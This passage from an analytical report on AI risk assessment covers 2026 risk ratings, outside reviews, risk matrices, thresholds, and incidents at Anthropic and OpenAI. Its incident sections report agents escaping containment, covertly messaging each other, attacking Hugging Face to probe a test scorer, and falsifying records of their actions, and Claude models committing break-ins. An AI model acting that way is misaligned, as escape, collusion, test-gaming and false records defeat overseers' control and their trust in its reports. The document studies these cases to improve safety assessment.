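Misbehaviour can also go unseen because nobody looks in the right place. One of the four break-ins by Claude models took place in January 2026, a month before Anthropic rated this kind of risk "very low". According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company didn't find it until August, even though the models in these incidents hadn't tried to hide anything. So even if the claim about covert capabilities is true, a clean record is reassuring only if Anthropic can also show that somebody was looking for misbehaviour. Anthropic has since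 searched much more widely, so the lack of worse incidents is now much stronger evidence of low risk than it was in February.

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment "very low" in February and "low" in August. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company attributed the change to the recent cybersecurity incidents. In its own argument, Anthropic concludes that its claims imply a "very low" risk but chooses "low" as a precaution because of increased uncertainty. These explanations are consistent, since the incidents gave Anthropic reason to doubt its reasoning without showing that a catastrophe was close.

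Greater uncertainty is a good reason to raise an estimate of a very small risk, because the true figure can be far above the estimate but only slightly below it. Suppose an argument implies a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, but there is a 10% chance that the argument is wrong and the true figure is 5%. The overall chance is then 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5%, or 0.59%, nearly six times the original estimate.

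Mowshowitz agrees that the uncertainty justifies "low" and points out that the claims couldn't have supported "very low", because Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low" and the total risk can't be lower than one of its parts. This would have been obvious if the risks had been expressed as numbers.

It is hard to tell what a rating of "low" or "very low" means. In June, Anthropic corrected the summary of the Mythos 5 system card, changing the alignment risk from "low" to "very low" to match a later section. Seven weeks later, the August report rated the risk "low", so a reader who had seen only the uncorrected summary would have noticed no change. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary, notes that the rating for known chemical and biological weapons also worsened, though neither rating rose above "low".

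If "very low" means 0.01% and "low" means 1%, the risk rose a hundredfold, but if they mean 1% and 2%, it only doubled. People also use these words differently depending on the stakes. A 1% chance of rain is low, but few people would board a plane with a 1% chance of crashing. Anthropic could reduce the ambiguity by giving a range and a period, such as "between 0.1% and 1% over the next year". The range would rest on judgement, as the word "low" does, but readers could compare it with the range in the next report.

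### What outside reviewers can check

The evaluation organisation METR has reviewed Anthropic's arguments since the 2025 pilot, when it agreed with the company's assessment of the risk. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the August argument for METR. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it made no redactions. METR made minor changes in response to feedback and kept all its conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, writes that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low.

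A reviewer who reads only the developer's report can find gaps in the reasoning, but can't easily find out what the developer left out or never noticed. The veto over publication raises the same problem as a model that can hide, because a favourable review is reassuring only if an unfavourable one would also have been published. It helps that METR has published sharp criticism of Anthropic before.

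METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but thought that evaluation awareness might have weakened the alignment assessment. It also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, which suggested there might be more. METR was more confident partly because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A developer doesn't have a record of public use when it first decides whether to release a model.

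METR was harsher in May about the February argument that Anthropic's models posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model. METR (2026) found that the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests, but would probably have rejected it based on Anthropic's evidence alone.

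After both reviews, METR expected Anthropic to revise its public report, but neither review overturned the rating. METR's involvement may have had a bigger effect by accident, because Anthropic found the January break-in while gathering transcripts to share with METR.

METR had much more access for its November assessment of the automated-research section of the August report. Anthropic shared a private version of the report and extensive other data. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether it had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. That disagreement matters even though both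 rated the risk as low, because an early warning is only useful if it comes while the risk is still low.

Some critics doubt that METR is independent enough for this work. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with such close ties to a client would normally have to step aside. METR has published criticism despite these ties, but nobody can tell whether a reviewer without them would have been tougher. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have requested its own outside review of the August report, but Mowshowitz noted after publication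 that it had not.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outsiders should spend less effort checking companies' safety cases and more producing new evidence, and should publish as much of that evidence as they can. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, thinks companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. With published evidence, readers would still have to trust that the evaluators weren't lying, but they could form their own view of what the evidence meant. This would make METR's social ties matter less, although it wouldn't help with evidence that a company redacts or never shares. METR has moved in this direction with its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally.

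### OpenAI's safety cases

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, day-to-day operations and the investigation of misalignment incidents. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability adds complexity, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

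In November, OpenAI announced that it had introduced safety cases and now requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before public release. The timing matters because a bad review can still stop the next step. Anthropic also reviews models before its staff use them, but the August report came out a month after the date it describes, when Model 2 was already in heavy use.

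OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, also from November, describes a pilot in which four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, assess its models and safeguards from a secure site at the company. The pilot's rules cover conflicts of interest, cool-off periods, disputes and publication. Anthropic has also committed to embedded evaluators and named METR as an example. If both companies rely on METR, a blind spot in METR's methods could weaken both safety cases.

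## Comparing risks and deciding which call for action

A developer can use a safety case to argue that one risk is acceptably low. Officials with a limited budget also have to compare many risks to decide which to deal with first. People make four kinds of comparison, and each is fair only if certain things are the same on both sides.

| Comparison | Example | What must stay the same |
|---|---|---|
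| One AI risk with another | Sabotage by a model and help for weapon-makers | The threshold of harm, the period, and whether safeguards are included |
| AI with another hazard | AI and nuclear war | All of those and, where possible, the kind of evidence, with no harm counted under both |
| One model with another | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol | Tasks, tools, token limits, number of attempts and safeguards |
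| The world with and without a system | Blackouts with a model on sale and without it | Everything else, including the other models attackers could use |

In February 2026, Anthropic rated four AI risks side by side. It rated the risk from automated research "very low", the risks from sabotage and from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible", and the risk from novel weapons "low", with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic described the novel weapons as capable of damage far beyond that of COVID-19, so risks with similar ratings could differ greatly in expected deaths. If "low" meant a 1 in 1,000 chance of 50 million deaths from a novel weapon, and "very low" meant a 1 in 10,000 chance of 100,000 deaths from a known one, the expected deaths would be 50,000 and 10, a 5,000-fold difference. The Delphi study of 24 risks reduced this problem by using the same levels of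 harm and the same five-year period for every risk.

Comparing AI with other hazards is harder because the evidence differs so much. The flu pandemics of 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, together with COVID-19, suggest a rate of roughly one pandemic every 20 years. The 80 years since 1945 without a nuclear war rule out only a yearly chance above about 3.7%, by the same calculation as for a model that has shown no failures in testing. AI has no such record, so any estimate of its risk is mostly judgement. The categories also overlap, since an epidemic caused with AI would count under both AI and pandemics.

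OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) shows what a fair comparison of two models requires. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious browser flaws made public more recently. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. But OpenAI gave Astra a level of access meant for defensive work, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do with it. In a separate test of attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for hacking help and Sol refused 59%. Sol complied almost five times as often, so a criminal might get more help from the less capable model.

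### Marginal and absolute risk

For the power supplier, the yearly chance of a long outage was 0.1% with AI and 0.025% without it. These figures don't measure the effect of removing a single model from the market, because attackers could use another one.

Anthropic's February report defines *marginal* risk as the risk its systems add to the risk from other developers' systems. It defines *absolute* risk as the risk across the industry if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's, though the term usually means the total risk, whoever causes it. Suppose a careful developer's models have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, and four careless rivals' models have a 1% chance each. If the risks are independent, the careful developer's marginal risk is about 0.1% and its absolute risk, by Anthropic's definition, is about 0.5%. The total risk is about 4%. Anthropic's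 definition is still useful for judging whether a company's practices would be good enough if everyone adopted them.

Marginal risk measures what one developer adds, which is what that developer can control. But every developer can truthfully call its share small. Suppose five companies sell models that are equally useful for attacking the power supplier. If one company withdraws its model, attackers switch to another and the risk stays at 0.1%. Each company's marginal risk is therefore zero, even though the five together account for three-quarters of the risk. The Shapley value would assign each company a fifth of their combined contribution, or 0.015 percentage points. That is a reasonable way to divide responsibility, but it doesn't predict what would happen if one company withdrew.

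Tse and colleagues point out that the baseline also rises with each release, so small increases compound. If each new model adds 5% to the existing risk, the risk after 20 releases is about 2.65 times as high (1.05²⁰). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that several developers measure risk relative to competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry. According to *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*, OpenAI has said it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If two companies have rules like this, each could use the other's lower standards to justify its own.

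Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues for taking competitors into account. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing its own models' risk to acceptable levels, whatever other developers did. Anthropic now argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company says this situation hasn't arisen yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

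This argument is much weaker for a company that is clearly ahead, because no rival can immediately replace its model. Anthropic partly accepts this. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model, it promises to delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

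If Anthropic thinks the industry-wide risk is high but justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that its own contribution is small, it must also publish how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how this comparison affected its assessment, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If this argument is a major factor in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report.

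GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concludes that it is better for a company to be honest about such constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. But GovAI worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both points seem right. Marginal risk is relevant to a company deciding whether to withdraw a model, but a government should look at the total risk because it can set rules for all five companies at once.

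### What a risk matrix hides

A *risk matrix* is a grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other. Assessors put each risk in a cell, and the cell's rating tells managers how urgent it is. Here is a simple one:

| Chance in a year | Under 1,000 deaths | 1,000 to 1 million deaths | Over 1 million deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10% | Medium | High | High |
| 1% to 10% | Low | Medium | High |
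| Under 1% | Low | Low | Medium |

The matrix's main flaw is that very different risks can share a cell. The middle cell, rated "medium", includes both a 1% chance of 1,000 deaths and a 10% chance of a million deaths. The first gives 10 expected deaths and the second gives 100,000, which is 10,000 times as many.

A matrix can also rank risks in the wrong order, leading a manager to deal with the smaller one first. A 2% chance of 2,000 deaths is rated "medium" and gives 40 expected deaths. A 0.9% chance of 900,000 deaths is rated "low" but gives 8,100 expected deaths, about 200 times as many.

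The ratings depend on how the assessor divides up the risks. Suppose there is a 12% chance that an attack on a power company kills at least 1,000 people, which counts as "high". If the assessor lists attacks by criminals and attacks by states separately, at 6% each, both are rated "medium" and the chart no longer shows a "high" risk.

Narrower bands help, but even with bands that each cover only a factor of ten, the expected deaths within a cell can differ by a factor of 100. It is better to plot each risk as a point, with lines showing the uncertainty and the numbers next to the point. A matrix is still convenient for starting a discussion, as long as nobody uses it to set a budget.

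Even accurate estimates of each risk's size aren't enough to decide which to address first, because some risks are much cheaper to reduce than others. Suppose $100 million could either cut a risk of 1,000 expected deaths a year by 1% or halve a risk of 100 expected deaths a year. Spending it on the larger risk would save 10 lives a year, while spending it on the smaller one would save 50.

### Thresholds and tiers

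Developers and regulators use thresholds to decide in advance what they will do about a finding. A *capability threshold* concerns what a model can do, while a *risk threshold* concerns how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. *Risk tiers* divide the range of expected harm into several bands, each with its own response. Here is how each could work, with invented limits:

| Tool | Finding | Action |
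|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | A model can take over a hardened network unaided | The developer adds safeguards before releasing it |
| Risk threshold | The chance of a long outage is above 0.05% a year | The power supplier must reduce it before connecting any new system |
| Risk tiers | The chance is below 0.01%, from 0.01% to 0.1%, or above 0.1% | The supplier holds yearly drills, adds night staff, or cuts the link between its offices and the control network |

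Capability thresholds are the easiest to apply because a developer can test its own model. But they leave out who would use the model and how good the defences are. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* recommends pairing each capability threshold with a safeguard threshold. For example, if a model completes half of all attacks on a practice network, its filters must stop 99% of harmful requests. A developer that can't reach 99% has to pause. The developer also needs a risk model to show that 99% is enough.

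*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) recommends classifying a system by risk tier repeatedly, from before training until after release. Some safeguards would be compulsory for every system in a tier, while others would reduce the risk enough to move a system into a lower tier. If no safeguards can make the risk acceptable, the developer shouldn't release the system.

Caputo and colleagues prefer numerical tiers where the estimates are good enough. They think cyberattacks are a promising case because records already exist and minor harms will probably appear before major ones. For harms that are hard to quantify, they suggest tiers based on scenarios, with the full scenario as the top tier and partial versions of it as the lower tiers. For loss of control, the top tier might be an AI agent that runs on outside computers and can't be shut down, and a lower tier might be an agent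 that briefly leaves its sandbox before staff stop it.

Thresholds can also affect what a company does before it reaches them. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by someone who helped METR develop the idea in 2023, says one goal was to make developers work more urgently on safeguards. A company that has promised not to train a more capable model without certain protections has a strong reason to build them early.

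### What happened when a model became "Critical"

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it.

A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical systems and develop working attacks that exploit them, without human help. The second is to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

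On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out this level for Astra. According to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company then paused work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training and tests. Acting before it had proof was sensible, because proof might have come only after the model had been running for weeks with weaker protection. But the extra monitoring uses about 20% more computing power, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

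By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra was Critical. Astra had broken out of a hardened browser and run commands on the computer underneath. It had also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened safeguards, then released Astra on 3 September (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking skills. The UK institute's network tests later supported the rating.

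The threshold changed what OpenAI did, but several steps depended on how the company interpreted its own words. A strict reader could object that one browser and one operating system aren't "many" systems. OpenAI took the more cautious reading, but another company under more commercial pressure might not have.

OpenAI's decision to release Astra depended on whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. In OpenAI's test, Astra complied with 8.5% of forbidden requests, although other layers of protection might have blocked some of those. OpenAI did not state in its announcement what rate would have been too high. The company writes the threshold, runs most of the tests and decides whether the results are good enough. An internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

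### How Anthropic's thresholds changed in 2026

The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model if it was far enough below the capability thresholds or if the required safeguards were in place. To apply this rule, Anthropic had to be able to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic (2026) said on 10 February that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the threshold for automating AI research, but that this was becoming harder to establish and the judgement was more subjective than the company would like.

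Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the policy. The new version separates what the company plans to do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic doesn't promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations if its competitors don't.

Anthropic then revised the threshold for automated research in April and again in July. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress reaches double its earlier pace, automated research is a plausible cause, and further acceleration seems likely. In April, Anthropic clarified that "double" refers to progress in AI's abilities, not to researchers' productivity. If better algorithms and more computing power together normally produce a ninefold improvement in a year, doubling the pace means two years'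 improvement in one, or 81-fold.

The July revision covers the case where AI speeds up research but something else slows it down. Suppose a chip shortage would have cut the yearly improvement from ninefold to threefold, but help from AI models keeps it at ninefold. AI has doubled what the pace of progress would have been without it, because a ninefold improvement equals two threefold improvements in a row (3 × 3 = 9). But the overall pace hasn't changed, so the threshold isn't met.

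Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should identify the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady trend might stay steady. That is a fair reading of the threshold's purpose, but it means a company could come to rely on AI for half its progress without crossing the threshold, and could then speed up suddenly when the chip shortage ended.

The threshold for novel weapons changed in May. The policy now refers to weapons whose effects could be as bad as those of COVID-19 or worse, whereas the February risk report described damage far beyond that. The new wording covers more cases, at least on severity. The policy also suggests comparing a team's need for rare experts with what that need would be if the best AI models were still those of 2023. This is a good way to keep the baseline from rising with each release.

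Revisions like these can be made in good faith, since first attempts to define something new are often wrong. Anthropic publishes a log of its changes, usually with reasons, so outsiders can judge whether a new threshold is clearer or just harder to cross.

### Numbers in nuclear power, words in AI

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark for damage to a reactor's core is 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, though this is not a legal maximum. If 100 reactors all ran exactly at the benchmark, there would be one such accident per century on average. The chance of two in the same decade would be only about 0.5%, so if that happened, it would be strong evidence that the risk estimates were too low.

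AI developers mostly define their risk thresholds in words rather than numbers. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* compares the thresholds for hacking in their 2025 frameworks. Google's refers to "sufficient uplift", Amazon's to "material uplift" and Microsoft's to "meaningful uplift". If a trial found that an AI system raised novices' chance of success from 5% to 10%, reasonable people could disagree about whether the system had met any of these thresholds.

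*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 review, found this kind of vagueness throughout the industry. Researchers at SaferAI scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

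| Area | Median score | Best existing practice |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

No company reached 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Companies used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them, and most said only that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development. The gap in governance is the most striking because a company could copy much of the best practice from its competitors without new science.

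The scores are partly subjective, and they measure what companies promised in writing, not what they did or how well they did it. SaferAI also builds numerical risk models, so it isn't surprising that its criteria reward numbers. The review predates Anthropic's new policy and the changes to OpenAI's framework, so the individual scores are out of date. The complaint about undefined words still applies to OpenAI's Critical rating.

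### Whether to set numerical limits now

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* argues that thresholds should be numerical even when the estimates are uncertain, because numbers let people see when they are getting close to a threshold. People are also more likely to notice that a company has relaxed its standards if a limit moves from 0.1% to 1% than if "severe" becomes "very severe". A company that states no limit still accepts some level of risk through its choice of safeguards, but nobody else has a figure to dispute.

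A numerical limit could also help with the problem of small shares. If a government decided that the whole industry could impose at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of a given catastrophe each year, it could allow each of ten developers a 1 in 10,000 chance. No developer could then excuse its risk by pointing to a more dangerous rival, although the developers would probably argue about how to divide the total.

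The main argument against numerical limits is that the estimates aren't good enough to enforce them. Suppose the limit is 0.1% a year and the best estimate of a model's risk is 0.3%, with a plausible range from 0.01% to 10%. Assessors can't tell whether the model is over the limit, and a company that wants to release it can probably find assumptions that give 0.09%. The result would look more objective than a judgement expressed in words without being any more reliable. Caputo and colleagues acknowledge that the uncertainty is unacceptably large for some risks, and that harms such as damage to fundamental rights may never fit a numerical scale.

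Anthropic adds that it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will be enough. It has found fixed lists of safeguards too rigid for future models, so it asks for a strong argument that the safeguards are enough. This approach makes it easier to respond to new dangers, but also easier for a company to accept a weak argument from its own staff.

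One compromise is to apply the limit to the top of the range. The model in the example would fail, because its risk could be as high as 10%, but it would pass if better evidence narrowed the range to between 0.01% and 0.08%. This would give developers a reason to produce better evidence. For loss of control, though, perhaps nobody could bring the top of the range low enough, and the rule would effectively ban very capable models. People would disagree about whether that is a flaw in the rule or the right outcome.

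Developers could also set limits for earlier events that are easier to measure. The nuclear limit, for example, applies to core damage, which engineers can estimate fairly well, rather than to deaths. Three Mile Island's core partly melted without killing anyone at the time. Comparable events for AI include an agent leaving its sandbox unnoticed, or a tester getting past a model's safeguards within a day.

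That seems the most useful place to start with numbers, while scenario-based tiers cover harms that nobody can estimate well. The power supplier expects its agent to switch off an alarm unnoticed about once a year. To meet a limit of once in ten years, it would have to cut the share of such incidents that staff miss from 20% to 2%, and it could use drills to check its progress.

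## Checking assessments against later events

If a developer promises to keep the risk of a catastrophe below 0.1% a year, later events can hardly show whether it succeeded. Suppose one assessor puts the yearly risk at 1%, another puts it at 0.1%, and ten years pass without a catastrophe. The chance of this is about 90% if the yearly risk is 1% (0.99¹⁰) and 99% if it is 0.1% (0.999¹⁰). Someone who initially thought the two figures equally likely to be right would still give the higher one a 48% chance.

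The evidence would favour the lower figure by 20 to 1 only after about 330 years without a catastrophe. A catastrophe would favour the higher figure by about 10 to 1, but too late to be much use. AI systems also change so quickly that one decade's record would be a poor guide to the next decade.

The LEAP panel's and AIRO's figures for a catastrophe by 2030 have the same problem. Other harms are even harder to assess this way because, as Carpenter and colleagues point out, analysts haven't anticipated them, so nobody has given a probability to check against later events.

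### Parts of an estimate that events can test

Assessors can check the parts of an estimate much sooner than the total. Suppose 50 companies like the power supplier pool their records. If the supplier's event tree is right for all of them, they should have one long outage between them every 20 years, but about ten intrusions into office networks every two years. Only one of those ten should reach a control network. If four do, the tree is probably wrong, because it implies only a 1.3% chance of four or more. If the true rate were four in ten, each supplier's yearly risk of a long outage would be 0.4% instead of 0.1%, and the suppliers could learn this before anyone lost power. The evidence would be weaker if one gang had used the same flaw all four times.

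*Near misses*, in which some barriers fail but the harm doesn't follow, are useful because they are more common than disasters. But people also record more of them when they search harder, as Anthropic did when it found its fourth break-in, so an assessor should note how thorough the search was.

Forecasts of capability can be checked within weeks. OpenAI could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, and less than four weeks later it gave Astra that rating. Claims about safeguards can often be checked even sooner, if someone thinks to do so.

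### The filters that weren't running

Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons, and first released models with these filters in May 2025. Until April 2026, the filters didn't run on the platforms where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), about 50,000 people had access to the models through these platforms without the filters, and produced around 133 million exchanges.

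A setting that Anthropic intended only for internal use had switched off the blocking. It had also switched off the logging, so no flagged conversation reached a reviewer. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and Anthropic found that many of them couldn't have screened out the people the filters were meant to stop. Anthropic thinks an attacker could probably have got a job with one of these vendors, for example as a red teamer.

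The filters may have worked as well as Anthropic's tests suggested, but the assumption that they covered all the traffic was wrong. The February risk report left out the contractor platforms. Suppose a filter stops 99% of the harmful requests it checks, but 5% of traffic bypasses it. It then stops only about 94% of all harmful requests (0.95 × 0.99), so about six times as many get through, and an attacker who knows about the gap gets through every time. Testing the filter harder wouldn't reveal the gap. A better check is to take a harmless request that should trigger the filter and send it through every route to the model.

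Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors and other users of the platforms had written during those eleven months:

| Transcripts flagged as high risk | Number | How many staff read |
|---|---|---|
| From Anthropic's own teams | 757 | Not reported |
| From deliberate red teaming | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Others | 62 | All |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations could have served either good or harmful purposes. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

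That is fairly reassuring about ordinary contractors, but less so about an attacker hired as a red teamer, whose transcripts would have been among the 378. A random sample of 30 with no misuse is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with more than 30 harmful transcripts among the rest. The search also depended on Sonnet 5 flagging the right conversations. Anthropic could measure how many harmful conversations Sonnet 5 misses by including some known examples.

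Anthropic changed its February rating for known chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low", a separate decision from the change to its misalignment rating. The correction was right even if nobody exploited the gap in the safeguards, because the rating describes how likely harm was with the safeguards that were actually running.

The discovery also made Anthropic think it more likely that it had other gaps of this kind. In April, an outsider had told the company that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview without the biological filters. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it.

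A developer can estimate how many gaps remain by having two teams search separately. Suppose team A finds eight gaps and team B finds six, four of which A also found. Team B found half of A's gaps, so it probably found about half of all the gaps, which puts the total at about 12. Together the teams found ten, so about two remain. The estimate will be too low if both teams overlook the same places. For example, neither team would have found the missing filters if neither had thought of contractors.

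### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI had several chances to revise its assumptions before its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. During training in May and June, agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart and offline found ways to leave each other messages and reach the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that an internal team saw some of this in late May, but that the leaders who later handled the security response didn't realise how important it was.

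A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found and carried on. Two days after the fix, the agents rebuilt their message board by a different method, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). They then attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI found the activity through its security monitoring on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed a break-in.

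METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 agents took part in the attack. Early accounts described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers to a hacking test. METR found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they wrongly believed it would also check their method.

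The attack contradicted some earlier claims and left others standing:

| Subject | Earlier claim | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Success on practice networks may not carry over to real companies | Contradicted for large groups of agents |
| Propensity | Models that cheat do so alone, using simple shortcuts | Contradicted |
| Propensity | Models break rules to complete tasks, not to pursue aims of their own | Mostly stands |
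| Propensity | The safeguards on public products make such behaviour much rarer | Stands, on OpenAI's evidence |
| Containment | Agents can't reach the internet or each other | Contradicted repeatedly |
| Containment | Monitoring models' reasoning would catch an attack in time | Untested, because OpenAI wasn't using it on these evaluations |

The agents got into a real company's systems without human direction, which is much stronger evidence of capability than a test on a practice network. But hundreds of them worked for days with reduced safeguards and a very large amount of computing power, so the attack is weak evidence about what a hobbyist could do with one agent and $1,000.

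The findings on propensity surprised even the investigators. Cotra's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) lists five things Cotra had been wrong about: the scale of the attack, the amount of messaging, the agents' goals, their willingness to risk failing their own tasks to help the group, and their efforts to falsify records of what they had done. Falsified records are a particular problem for assessors, who rely on them. METR found falsification in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale.

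The agents' behaviour also suggests that copies of a model may neither act independently nor all behave alike. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another told it to go ahead. Others saw what was happening and refused to join in. A risk model therefore also needs to allow for misbehaviour that spreads from one agent to another.

OpenAI could probably have predicted which tasks the trouble would start with. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from this group. Impossible tasks were already known to encourage cheating, so an assessor could have counted the unsolved ones before the test began.

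The claims about safeguards held up partly because OpenAI tested them afterwards. It found that the software and instructions it uses for ChatGPT could cut the agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. It also calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This second result may be too optimistic, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitors better at detecting this kind of behaviour. In a separate replay of a small set of internal cases, OpenAI found that new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions, and it judged the ones they missed to be minor. Replaying past cases is an easy way to check whether a safeguard would stop a known problem, but seeing how it handles a new problem is a better test.

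### The training pauses

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes a two-week pause in some of the company's reinforcement learning over the summer. Then, on 20 September, an agent in a training run got past the company's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI explained that its safety case had assumed that the model was cut off from the live internet and that monitors would notice if it ever got through. OpenAI stopped the run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October.

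Agents had now reached the internet in May, July and September, through different gaps, despite the claim that they couldn't. Closing each gap was necessary, but it didn't justify returning to the original confidence in that claim. After two failures, an assessor should expect a third and ask how quickly staff would notice it and what the agent could do in the meantime. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also reports in its headline that a kill switch failed. Staff can use a drill to check the claim that a shutdown works.

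### Writing predictions that can fail

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, an October 2026 Belfer Center paper by Stephen Casper, Max Kamachee and colleagues, makes nine predictions about how the first major cyber, biological or chemical attack that AI makes possible may happen.

Predicting the form of an attack has an advantage over giving only a probability, because one attack can show whether the forecaster understood how such attacks happen. But the prediction can't fail until an attack occurs. A judge also has to decide whether the attack was "major" and whether AI enabled it, so forecasters should define both in advance, for example by setting a minimum number of deaths and requiring that AI completed a step the attackers couldn't have managed otherwise. They can add a separate prediction with a deadline, such as a 20% chance of at least one such attack by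 the end of 2028, which can be scored even if no attack occurs.

Other recent forecasts would be easier to check with a few additions. The dates and thresholds in the last column are invented, except where they follow from the forecast:

| Forecast | What it lacks | A version that could fail |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: open-source models will soon match the abilities seen in the attack | A date and a test | By the end of February 2027, an open-weight model matches GPT-5.6 Sol on a named hacking test (60%) |
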